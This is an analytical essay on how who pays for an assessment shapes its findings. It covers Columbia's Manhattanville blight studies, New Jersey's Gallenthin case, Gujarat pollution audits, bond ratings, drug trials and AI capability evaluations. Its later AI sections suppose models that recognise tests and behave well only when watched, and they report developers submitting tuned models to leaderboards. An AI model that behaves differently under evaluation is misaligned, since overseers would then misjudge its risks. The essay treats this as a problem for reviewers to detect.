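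Earth Tech's report is good evidence that many of the buildings were in bad repair, but weak evidence that the neighbourhood was blighted. A better second study would have applied the statute to the site without using AKRF's report, and someone who could accept either finding would have chosen the assessor. ESDC should also have stopped using AKRF's study. As Richter noted, ESDC said in its final determination that it had relied on AKRF's facts and analysis.

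### Damage by the beneficiary

Even an ideal assessor in 2008 would have examined a neighbourhood that Columbia already largely controlled. In Catterson's account, Columbia had forced out tenant businesses, removed at least half the tenants from each of 17 buildings, left building code violations uncorrected, and let leaks continue when minor repairs would have stopped the decay. ESDC received regular updates on Columbia's purchases throughout, and commissioned its own study only after Columbia had most of the site. Catterson found no evidence that the area was blighted before Columbia took control.

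This went too far, because it ignored Urbitran's survey, which, as Ciparick pointed out, began in 2003 and found ample evidence of deteriorating buildings and unsanitary conditions. Earth Tech had also found that very little had been built in the area since 1961. Columbia was not the only neglectful owner, either. Earth Tech reported that Tuck-It-Away's four parcels had, on average, more than three times as many building violations as the parcels Columbia had bought in recent years. One of Tuck-It-Away's buildings had to be evacuated in 2008 because it was close to collapse.

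Ciparick wrote that Columbia was "only beginning" to buy property when Urbitran did its survey, but she noted in a footnote that Columbia owned 51% of the properties by October 2003. Urbitran did not report until August 2004, so Columbia may already have owned some of the properties it surveyed.

A new owner can empty a building in a few months, but a sound building usually takes longer to become dilapidated. So Urbitran's evidence of physical decay probably reflects years of neglect by earlier owners. The vacancies that AKRF recorded in 2007 are much weaker evidence, because Columbia could have caused many of them and stood to gain from doing so.

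Urbitran's study was the earliest of the three, and no judge identified any tie between the firm and Columbia. It was the best evidence ESDC had on whether Manhattanville was run down before the university arrived. Columbia's project manager explained in a January 2005 email that the draft blight study might be changed or replaced because ESDC's standards differed from the city's. That difference may have justified a new study, but it did not justify giving the work to Columbia's consultant.

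### Atlantic Yards

AKRF had already done the blight study for another disputed project, Atlantic Yards in Brooklyn. The developer Bruce Ratner announced plans in December 2003 to build a basketball arena and a group of towers there on 22 acres. More than half of the site lay in an area that the city had marked for renewal since 1968, and nobody disputed that this part was blighted. The argument was about the blocks to the south, where developers had recently been turning old factories into expensive flats. ESDC first described those blocks as blighted in 2005, and AKRF's study the next year supported that description.

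AKRF had a prior connection here too. ESDC's contract was written on the assumption that the firm had already analysed the project's economic effects for a company called FCR Sports, apparently part of Ratner's Forest City Ratner group. Chief Judge Lippman wrote that the developer had retained the consultants, while Judge Smith wrote that ESDC had. Perhaps both had, for different work, but a homeowner would also have had difficulty finding out whom the assessor worked for.

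The courts upheld the finding anyway. The majority in *Matter of Develop Don't Destroy (Brooklyn) v Urban Dev. Corp* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2009) acknowledged that blight had become an extremely elastic concept. It attributed this mainly to the concept itself, which it thought permits almost any use, rather than to consultants eager to please the developers who pay them. If the majority was right, replacing AKRF with a firm that had no ties to Ratner might have changed little.

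Catterson reluctantly voted with the majority in that case and proposed a different safeguard, which was to have the assessor judge the southern blocks as they stood when Ratner announced the project in 2003. An announcement can cause some of the decay that a later study finds, because owners have little reason to repair buildings the state may take, and other developers stay away. A fixed date would exclude that decay and stop a beneficiary from profiting from its own neglect. In Manhattanville the natural date would have been 2002, before Columbia began buying in earnest. Ohio's stricter definition of blight lacks this protection because it depends on the present condition of each parcel.

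The dispute reached the Court of Appeals in *Goldstein v. Urban Dev. Corp* (Lippman, 2009), which Ciparick applied to Columbia seven months later. Four judges upheld the takings on the merits, and two more upheld them because they thought the owners had sued too late. Smith, the only dissenter, thought that blight was a pretext and that letting ESDC decide whether its own project met the constitutional test made the agency "a judge in its own cause". His objection applies even when the assessor is independent, because an agency that has promoted the project for years still reads the report.

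In Columbia's case, Smith considered himself bound by *Goldstein* and joined the unanimous decision for the university. He said that the finding of blight in Manhattanville seemed to him "strained and pretextual", but no more so than the one in Brooklyn. The law review article *Let There Be Blight* attacks both decisions on similar grounds, accusing the court of endorsing highly biased studies and of accepting blight that the beneficiaries had created.

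### State rules on payment

Lippman acknowledged that the standard for finding blight might now be too low, with political appointees relying on "studies paid for by developers", but he said that only the legislature could raise it. The statute under which ESDC works encourages cooperation with developers by requiring a land-improvement project to offer private enterprise the maximum opportunity to take part. Tom cited that requirement when he rejected the charge that ESDC and Columbia had colluded.

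Since 2007, Ohio has required that the costs of a development plan be publicly financed. That rule would at least have cast doubt on an arrangement like Columbia's promise to cover ESDC's costs. But a rule about payment does not cover a consultant's other clients. If New York had paid for the blight study out of taxes, ESDC could still have hired AKRF while AKRF was working for Columbia. Preventing that requires a separate rule against hiring any firm that the beneficiary employs on the same project. New York's freedom-of-information ruling is weaker than such a ban because it exposes the shared consultant's correspondence but leaves the consultant in place.

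Neither rule would necessarily have let the owners keep their land. ESDC had also classified the campus as a "civic project", a category that covers educational buildings and does not require blight. Ciparick and five colleagues accepted this as an alternative ground for the takings. On their reasoning, ESDC could have taken the petrol stations and storage buildings even if every blight study had been rejected. Smith objected that the majority had considered only the wording of the statute and not the constitutional limit on public use.

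## Checking how the harm was projected

Readers have reason to distrust AKRF's blight study of Manhattanville because the firm worked for Columbia, but that does not prove the study was wrong. To judge whether it was, they have to follow the argument from the buildings to the conclusion. Most projections of harm go through the five steps below, and the assessor has some discretion at each.

| Step | What the assessor decides | In Manhattanville | In tests of an AI model |
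|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | what to measure | building condition, empty space, unbuilt floor space | answers to biology questions, simulated break-ins |
| Thresholds | what value counts as harmful | 25% empty, 60% or less of the permitted floor space | the score at which the developer must add safeguards |
| Aggregation | how to combine the indicators | one fault was enough | whether one alarming result is enough |
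| Baseline | what to compare the results with | the lots in 2006 and 2007, with no earlier year | people without the model, or with an older one |
| Inference | what the results imply about the future | continuing neglect | behaviour among millions of users |

If an assessor makes five defensible choices that each raise the final figure by 15%, the figure doubles. A reviewer who checks only whether each choice was reasonable may approve a result that is far too high.

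### Counting lots with at least one fault

AKRF checked each of the 67 lots for three faults: poor or critical physical condition, at least 25% of the space empty, and a building with 60% or less of the floor space that zoning allowed. It found at least one fault on 48 lots, or 72%, according to Catterson. Columbia also controlled 48 of the lots, though not necessarily the same ones. At least 29 lots must have been in both groups.

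Only 34 lots, or 51%, were in poor or critical condition. The other 14 were on the list solely because of empty space or small buildings, and including them raised the share to nearly three-quarters.

Counting every lot with at least one fault tends to produce a high total, even when each fault is uncommon. Suppose an assessor checks for five faults, each present on 20% of lots independently of the others. The chance that a lot has none of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about 67% of lots have at least one. If the assessor counted only lots with at least two faults, the share would fall to about 26%.

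Real faults are rarely independent, because empty buildings tend to decay. In the extreme case, the same lots have all five faults and the other 80% have none, which would mean a few very bad properties in a sound neighbourhood. A reader therefore needs to know how many lots had one fault, how many had two, and so on. AKRF wrote that the high proportion of properties with "multiple substandard conditions" suggested a long-term trend of poor maintenance. The 72% figure does not support this, because one fault was enough. (KKG's double counting in Norwood was a different error, since there a single defect appeared under several headings.)

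AKRF's total also means little without a comparison. Catterson objected to its use of unpainted block walls and loose awning supports as signs of blight, and thought an inspector could photograph similar defects in almost any New York neighbourhood. He may have been exaggerating, but AKRF could have tested his claim by inspecting a few dozen lots in another industrial district.

### One-storey buildings and the 60% cut-off

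Planners measure how intensively a lot is built on by its floor area ratio, the total floor space divided by the area of the lot. Manhattanville's zoning allowed a maximum ratio of two, enough for a two-storey building covering the whole lot. A one-storey building covering the whole lot has a ratio of one, or 50% of the maximum, so every one-storey building failed under AKRF's cut-off, however busy or well kept it was. A petrol station could not pass either, because it needs most of its lot open for cars.

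The city had intended this zoning for industry, where a single storey is often more practical. Catterson found no reason in the record for choosing 60%, and noted that the city's planning department used 50% to identify "underbuilt" lots. The owners' study used 40%. Under AKRF's cut-off, 39% of the area was underused, but under the owners' cut-off only 20% was. About half of the land AKRF counted as underused therefore lay between the two cut-offs. Any one-storey building that covered more than 80% of its lot would also fall between them.

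The useful information is the gap between the two sides' figures, neither of which is authoritative. If a finding halves when the cut-off moves by 20 percentage points, it depends more on the assessor's choice of cut-off than on the neighbourhood.

AKRF probably did not pick the 60% cut-off to suit Columbia. New York State had already applied it to well-maintained low-rise buildings in Brooklyn, which Labine (2009) complained about in *Your Building, Too, Could Be Declared 'Blight'*. A bad threshold can stay in use out of habit, without anyone intending to favour the beneficiary.

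The measure also depends on what the government permits. If a city raised the maximum ratio from two to six, a two-storey building that covered its lot would drop from 100% use to 33%. A city that wanted the land could make it count as underused by rezoning it.

### A baseline from before the purchases

The accounting firm Ernst & Young rated the same 67 lots for the city's 2002 master plan, before Columbia began buying on a large scale. It rated 54 of them in "fair" condition or better, so at most 13 (19%) were in worse condition. Five years later, AKRF rated 34 lots as poor or critical. Buildings seldom decay that fast, so the two firms probably used different scales. A reviewer should have asked AKRF to apply its scale to photographs or inspection records from 2002, if any survived.

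Urbitran's survey, which began in 2003, only partly fills the gap. Ciparick relied on it and noted in a footnote that it defined "dilapidated" as "significant evidence of aesthetic degradation", usually some combination of broken windows, peeling paint and damage to the façade. These are signs of neglect, but an owner can fix most of them in a few weeks.

The choice of baseline matters most when measuring vacancy. Fifteen lots met AKRF's threshold for vacancy, and Columbia owned 14 of them, according to The Eye's *Was Manhattanville Blighted?* (2010), an investigation by a student magazine at Columbia. At 635 West 125th Street, which Columbia had bought in 2002, the magazine found that several shops were still tenants in 2006. By 2007 AKRF rated the building's vacancy as critical. The owners' study used telephone directories to find out when tenants had left, and attributed ten of the fifteen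 vacancies to Columbia. The Eye warned that the directories might be unreliable. Even if they are, Columbia's ownership of 14 of the 15 lots makes vacancy nearly useless as a measure of the neighbourhood's health.

The evidence on physical decay is more mixed. The Eye found six properties where hazardous violations appeared after Columbia took over, including one that went from none to five. It also found properties where Columbia reduced violations or renewed leases. The state pointed to more than $6 million that Columbia had spent on urgent repairs.

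Richard Briffault, a property law professor, told The Eye that blaming a buyer for the condition of what it bought would lead developers to seek condemnation at once instead of negotiating. That would be a serious objection to a penalty, but an earlier baseline doesn't impose one. The developer may still buy the buildings and empty them, and the assessor doesn't count the resulting vacancies as blight. Another professor, Thomas Merrill, said a Columbia trustee would be upset to find the university spending heavily on buildings it was about to demolish. He meant this as a defence of Columbia, but it is also a good argument for the earlier baseline. If even a well-behaved buyer will let such buildings run down, their condition after the purchase is weak evidence of what would have happened without the project.

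### From unbuilt space to a forecast

AKRF's use of floor space as an indicator depends on the inference that owners who leave permitted space unbuilt must have been unable to make money from it, and therefore that demand is weak and the area will not recover by itself. Earth Tech reasoned similarly from the small number of new buildings since 1961, which it attributed to investors' long-standing lack of interest.

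Both facts have another explanation. Investors have little reason to build where the zoning allows only two storeys of industrial space. Julia Vitullo-Martin of the Regional Plan Association, a research and advocacy group, told The Eye that people who called Manhattanville blighted really meant it was underdeveloped, and she blamed decades of bad planning by the city. Brad Barr, a partner in a firm that owned several parcels there, said the firm had seen great potential in the area and had wanted to keep its property. It sold because it expected Columbia to end up with the whole site, so a measure of investor interest after 2003 would have missed owners like Barr.

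Showing a trend also requires measurements from more than one date. AKRF inferred a long-term decline mainly from the condition of the lots at the time of its study. Earth Tech inspected the lots about six months later and found 37 in poor or critical condition, compared with AKRF's 34. That is weak evidence of a trend, because the difference is small, the counts came from two different firms, and one owner controlled most of the site.

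New York's highest court did not object to any of this. Ciparick held that a finding of blight does not require precise percentages, and that ESDC had considered the site as a whole without relying on any single factor. This is partly reasonable, because an experienced planner may recognise a failing district that no formula would identify. But AKRF presented its judgment as a set of percentages, which readers tend to trust as measurements, and the court never asked whether the percentages were sound.

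Siegel, Hyman and van Buren argued in *The Trouble with Eminent Domain in New York* (2011) that the statute uses the word "substandard" without specifying a standard. They had represented Tuck-It-Away, so they were still arguing their client's case, but the observation is correct. A later ruling on another ESDC project, *AAG Management v NYS Urban Development*, repeats that blight should be understood "liberally".

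### Underuse in New Jersey: *Gallenthin v. Paulsboro*

New Jersey's highest court had already rejected underuse as a sufficient ground for taking land. The Gallenthin family owned 63 acres, mostly vacant wetland, in Paulsboro, a town of about 6,500 people. The town wanted to redevelop nearby industrial sites that BP and Dow had closed. The two companies hired the engineering firm URS to study their land. In 2002 URS mentioned the Gallenthin property as one possible route for an access road, but advised against it because of the wetlands and the ownership.

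The town then asked its own engineers, Remington & Vernick, to study the property. They reported that it was "not fully productive" because it was vacant and could instead bring in businesses, jobs and taxes. They did not mention the road. The town declared the land in need of redevelopment, which made it subject to eminent domain, and two courts upheld the decision.

In *Gallenthin Realty Development, Inc. v. Borough of Paulsboro*, Chief Justice Zazzali (2007) wrote the unanimous opinion reversing the lower court. The state's constitution permits the redevelopment of blighted areas, and he took blight to mean deterioration or stagnation that harms the surrounding property. If land were blighted whenever its owner could use it more profitably, most property in New Jersey would qualify. He read the statute to cover only land that has become stagnant because of problems such as defective titles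 or divided ownership, and the Gallenthins had a clear title.

He also criticised the evidence. The town had apparently not considered the benefits of wetlands, which protect drinking water and provide wildlife habitat. Courts should defer to a town's finding if substantial evidence supports it, but an expert's bare opinion does not qualify, and neither does a report that recites the statutory criteria and declares that the land meets them. Two lower courts had accepted a study that did not meet even this modest standard.

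Companies with an interest in the project paid for the URS study, but it was more careful than the one by the town's own engineers. URS gave reasons for leaving the Gallenthin land alone, while the engineers' finding was weak. A reviewer who checked only the source of the money would have distrusted the more careful study.

*Gallenthin* has turned out to be narrower than it first appeared. In *62-64 Main Street, L.L.C. v. Mayor*, Albin (2015) held for a three-to-two majority that it applied to only one of the statute's definitions of blight. The case concerned other definitions, which cover decayed or badly laid out property and do not require a town to show harm to neighbouring land. The dissenters called this a step backward. The buildings were vacant and crumbling, and the roof of one collapsed during the appeal, so the case was a poor test of how the court would treat a marginal study.

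In *Gallenthin v. Kaur*, Chen (2011) compared New Jersey with New York and argued that New York lets officials and developers substitute underuse for blight. Chen had opposed the town's broad reading of blight in the *Gallenthin* case as New Jersey's Public Advocate. In New Jersey, AKRF probably could not have relied on floor space alone, but the 34 lots in bad physical condition might still have been enough.

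### How a weak test hides harm in an AI model

Each questionable choice in Manhattanville made the harm look greater. An AI developer usually gains from a finding of low risk, so a reviewer should look for choices that make the danger look smaller. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, the developer usually tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

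A capability test can measure the wrong thing. Questions about pathogens may only show how much general microbiology a model knows. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find hidden text in a computer system, may require skill at puzzles more than the ability to carry out a real attack. The Forum also warns about how hard the test is. If it is too easy, models pass it long before they are dangerous. If it is too hard, a model may fail it and still be able to help with simpler attacks, so a score of zero on a very hard test is weak evidence of safety.

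The amount of effort put into testing also matters. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, scores were still rising at the largest token budget. A reviewer should ask for scores at several budgets and, if they are still rising, treat the highest score as a minimum. Closer checking can also lower a score, as it did with METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

An assessor needs many attempts to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing it in ten attempts is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. The chance rises to 64% in fifty attempts and reaches 95% in about 150. If fifty attempts produce no incident, the assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 6%. A 2% rate would still be possible, and it would produce 20,000 incidents in a million uses.

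This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble ordinary use. Fifty attempts with the same wording are less informative than fifty varied ones, because models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Models now sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary uses, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It then misbehaves in only 0.2% of tests, and the chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in fifty tests falls from 64% to about 10%. Running more tests would help a little, but not if the model recognised every one.

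Brundage and colleagues want auditors to guard against gaming and to protect the "ecological validity" of their tests, meaning how closely the test conditions match real use. An assessor could build tests from records of real tasks and report how often the model's output mentioned that the task might be a test. A low count is only mildly reassuring, because a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them.

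The rule for combining tests can also hide harm. Experts may identify several skills needed to make a weapon, and a developer may reason that a model lacking any one of them is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has all five skills, and each test has an independent 80% chance of detecting the skill it targets. All five tests will detect their skills only 33% of the time, so the developer would usually judge the model safe. The arithmetic is the same as for the five faults on a lot, but the rule that favours the beneficiary here is a demanding one, not a lax one as in Manhattanville.

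### How much a model helps a novice

Some assessors measure the danger more directly by giving one group of beginners a model and another only ordinary reference material, then comparing how many in each group complete a task. This avoids guessing what a test score means for a real user, but small groups give unreliable results. If the model raises beginners' success rate from 10% to 30%, a study with ten people in each group still has a 19% chance of finding that the group with the model did no better than the other. A developer that reported "no measurable benefit" from such a study would mislead readers about the model, even though the Report described the data accurately.

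The choice of comparison group raises the same problem as Columbia's purchases. If the second group uses the developer's previous model, the study measures only the latest improvement. If the threshold for concern is a gain of five percentage points and each of five successive models adds four, none of them crosses the threshold, but together they raise the success rate from 10% to 30%. Comparison with the previous model still helps someone decide whether one more release makes matters worse, but it should appear beside a comparison with people who have no AI model.

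The Forum suggests repeating a test when a developer reports that its model falls narrowly below a dangerous level. Repeating only the tests that put a model narrowly above that level would be a mistake. If a model's true ability is exactly at that level, each test is equally likely to put it on either side. A developer that accepts every low score, but repeats a high one and uses the second result, will report a high score only 25% of the time.

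### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, such as that the model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. A good safety case would have to include many of the choices AKRF left unexplained, so the format is an improvement on a list of test scores.

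Reviewers still find familiar errors in such reasoning. The Forum's list includes treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, as when a developer concludes from fifty clean attempts that a behaviour never occurs. It also includes selective use of data, circular arguments, and too much confidence that attackers will not find simple ways around the safeguards. Someone who reads only the documents learns how the developer meant the safeguards to work, but may not learn how they perform under attack. To its credit, the Forum admits this limit, even though its members benefit when a reader finds a safety case convincing.

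A numerical estimate of risk can be misleading even if every step in the calculation is correct, because the argument behind it may be wrong. The overall risk is

(chance that the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance that it is unsound × risk if it is)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, some 500 times the stated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possible flaw, so the reviewer should look for flaws in the argument rather than refine the one-in-a-million estimate.

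That chance of error is hard to estimate for AI models today. According to the Forum, tests of dangerous capabilities have no technical standards, so it is difficult to compare results from different assessors. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Readers should therefore treat a very small probability in a safety case as the developer's opinion.

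A safety case's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as developers change the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. A blight study could have used a similar clause, such as one cancelling the finding if a single buyer acquired half the lots.

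### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask for the following in either kind of study.

- A dated record of the method, written before the assessor collected any data. It should cover the indicators, the thresholds and the rule for combining them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as problems emerge, which is sensible if they record each change and the reason for it.
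- A baseline from before the beneficiary acted. For land, this means before the first purchase or announcement, and for an AI model, a comparison with people who have no such model.
- Results under alternative thresholds, including one that the other side would choose, and the value at which the conclusion would change.
- A list of the evidence that the assessor considered or received and then left out, with reasons. AKRF's report, for example, should have explained why it left out trends in property values and rents.
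- Data that someone else can re-analyse. For blight, the assessor can publish the ratings of each lot. Some AI test results would help an attacker, so the developer may have to show them to a second assessor in confidence.

A reviewer with only an afternoon should check the thresholds first, because the data already exist. Recalculating AKRF's figures at thresholds of 50% and 40% would have required a spreadsheet but no further visits to Manhattanville.

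## Whether payment changes the findings: the evidence

A reviewer who finds a badly chosen threshold cannot tell from that alone whether the beneficiary's money influenced the choice. Researchers have compared assessments made under different payment arrangements for factory pollution, bond ratings and drug trials, but there is much less evidence for AI.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an annual audit by an outside firm, and most choose and pay the auditor themselves. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, may not audit the same plant for more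 than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and randomly assigned 233 to new rules for two years and 240 to remain under the old ones.

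| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
| Who paid | the plant | a central fund |
| Fee | negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | none expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | none | from the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

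Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they were not competing for the work. Near the end of the second year, the staff also back-checked a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

At those plants, only 7% of the auditors' readings for particles in chimney smoke were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the back-checks. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks did. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

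Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. Under the old rules, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the back-checks found that 56% were, so at most 66% of the passing readings were correct. Under the new rules, about 92% of passing readings were correct.

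Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied when it audited under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its most severe penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for readings many times over the limit. The 0.21 figure also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings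 were genuine.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

The new rules changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, who checked the work and, later, how accuracy affected the auditor's pay. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The Gujarat results do not prove that paying auditors from a central fund reduces false reports, because no plant experienced that change alone.

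Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well separately. With central payment but no random assignment, plants could still have chosen a lenient auditor. A higher fee without back-checks would have let auditors keep the extra money and continue inventing readings. With back-checks alone, auditors who wanted more work would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency.

Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest which parts of the new rules mattered. Reported pollution at plants under those rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just when the accuracy bonus began. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump, but the timing suggests the bonus played a part. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old rules reported more accurately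 after a recent back-check, even though the plant still chose and paid them. Both findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helps, and a regulator could do both whoever pays the auditor.

False reporting did not stop, either. Under the new rules, 39% of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The experiment also lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

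### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

A change in who paid for credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a high rating lets the company that issues the bond borrow more cheaply. Agencies once charged investors for ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but its rival S&P did not until July 1974.

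*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, enough to cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. They rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P a larger fee or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if payment caused the increase.

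A higher rating can still be the right one. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them, and that their more optimistic ratings went with higher future profits. An issuer that hires an agency may also show it private information, so S&P's earlier ratings could have been too low because it lacked that information. Jiang and colleagues make a good case that payment changed the ratings, but they compared S&P's ratings with another agency's, not with what later happened to the companies.

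More recent comparisons are mixed. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the study included only one investor-paid agency, it is hard to separate the effect of who pays from the quality of that firm.

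Investors who pay for ratings also have an interest in the result. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants acting as raters leaned towards their investor client's position. The interest is particularly clear for American life insurers, which must hold more capital against riskier bonds. An insurer that buys a bond therefore gains from a high rating, as the issuer does.

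In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026) studied "private letter" ratings, which the rating agency discloses only to the investor who pays. The insurers facing the largest capital increases under a proposed rule increased their use of private ratings the most. Privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar publicly rated bonds, so investors evidently thought them riskier than their ratings implied. Part of the gap was because the bonds were hard to sell, which a rating does not measure. Judged by defaults alone, private ratings were about one notch too high (a notch is a step such as A to A-minus), and about three notches too high for bonds rated investment grade.

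Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports that Columbia researchers came to a similar view. KBRA, a rating agency with its own interest in the matter, questions their method and their reading of the evidence in *Private Credit*. The Columbia results cast doubt on any rule that only makes the user of a rating pay for it instead of the issuer, because the user may also want an inflated rating.

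### Drug trials: results, conclusions and questions

A company that pays for a trial of its own drug can influence which drugs the trial compares, what it measures, and how the article describes the results. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were also 17% less likely to agree with their own results. That last figure comes from only six papers, but it suggests a problem that repeating the measurements would not reveal, because an author can report a small benefit accurately and then call the drug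 a clear advance. The estimate for side effects was too imprecise to be useful.

The sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment) than the others, and Cochrane found no difference in the other standard safeguards it compared. A reviewer using an ordinary checklist of methodological faults would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

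Company-funded trials could produce more favourable results even if every trial were honest, because companies may fund trials of drugs they have reason to think are good or, less innocently, choose weak rivals for comparison. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies did both. The study removed the effect of these choices by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's manufacturer alone had funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

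Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in the comparison was about 50% larger when its own manufacturer was involved. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to an average advantage of 0.35. The choice of question cannot explain this, because trials with and without the manufacturer's involvement tested the same drugs. Oostrom could not explain it by differences in dose, length of trial or type of patient either, although a sponsor could have influenced things that the data did not include.

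Selective publication seems to be the main cause of the sponsorship effect. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for drugs without a sponsor. The sample contained results for only 23% of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom could find, including them would shrink the sponsorship effect by between 50% and 90%, though this estimate depends on strong assumptions.

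The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Other disclosure rules tightened around the same time, so registration may not account for all of the decline.

Some studies find that payment has little or no effect on numerical results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, an analysis of cardiovascular trials, found no association between industry involvement and the size of the treatment effect. But only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, so it could easily have missed an association. Oostrom's result for antipsychotic drugs alone was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

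*Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 industry-funded data sets with 25 others, all from network meta-analyses, which combine many trials to compare several treatments at once. All of the industry-funded analyses reached positive conclusions, compared with 80% of the others. But in the 18 pairs whose numbers could be compared, the estimated benefits did not differ importantly.

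### Evidence on AI evaluations

Direct evidence on AI consists mainly of individual cases, and none of them varies payment while holding the rest constant.

The best-known case involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This was a serious conflict of interest and a failure of disclosure, but it does not show that the score was wrong. Showing that would require comparing the score with o3's results on problems OpenAI had never seen.

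Meta's Llama 4 is better evidence of actual distortion, though not of distortion caused by payment. In 2025 Meta submitted to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, a version tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the model it released. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. An assessor with no financial tie to Meta would have reported the same misleading score if Meta had supplied the same version.

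*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also cites research showing that outside evaluations often produce substantially lower scores than developers report. Developers often use non-standard prompts that bring out more of a model's ability, which is a more ordinary explanation than the one for the similar gap between auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat. The developer's score may therefore be a better measure of what the model can do, although the outside score may be more useful for comparing models.

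These comparisons also cover tests where a high score helps sales, not tests of dangerous capabilities. If developers know best how to get the best performance from a model, an outside test of whether it can help make a weapon may understate the danger even when the assessor is independent. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks therefore cannot show how funding affects safety findings, and may even suggest the wrong direction for the effect.

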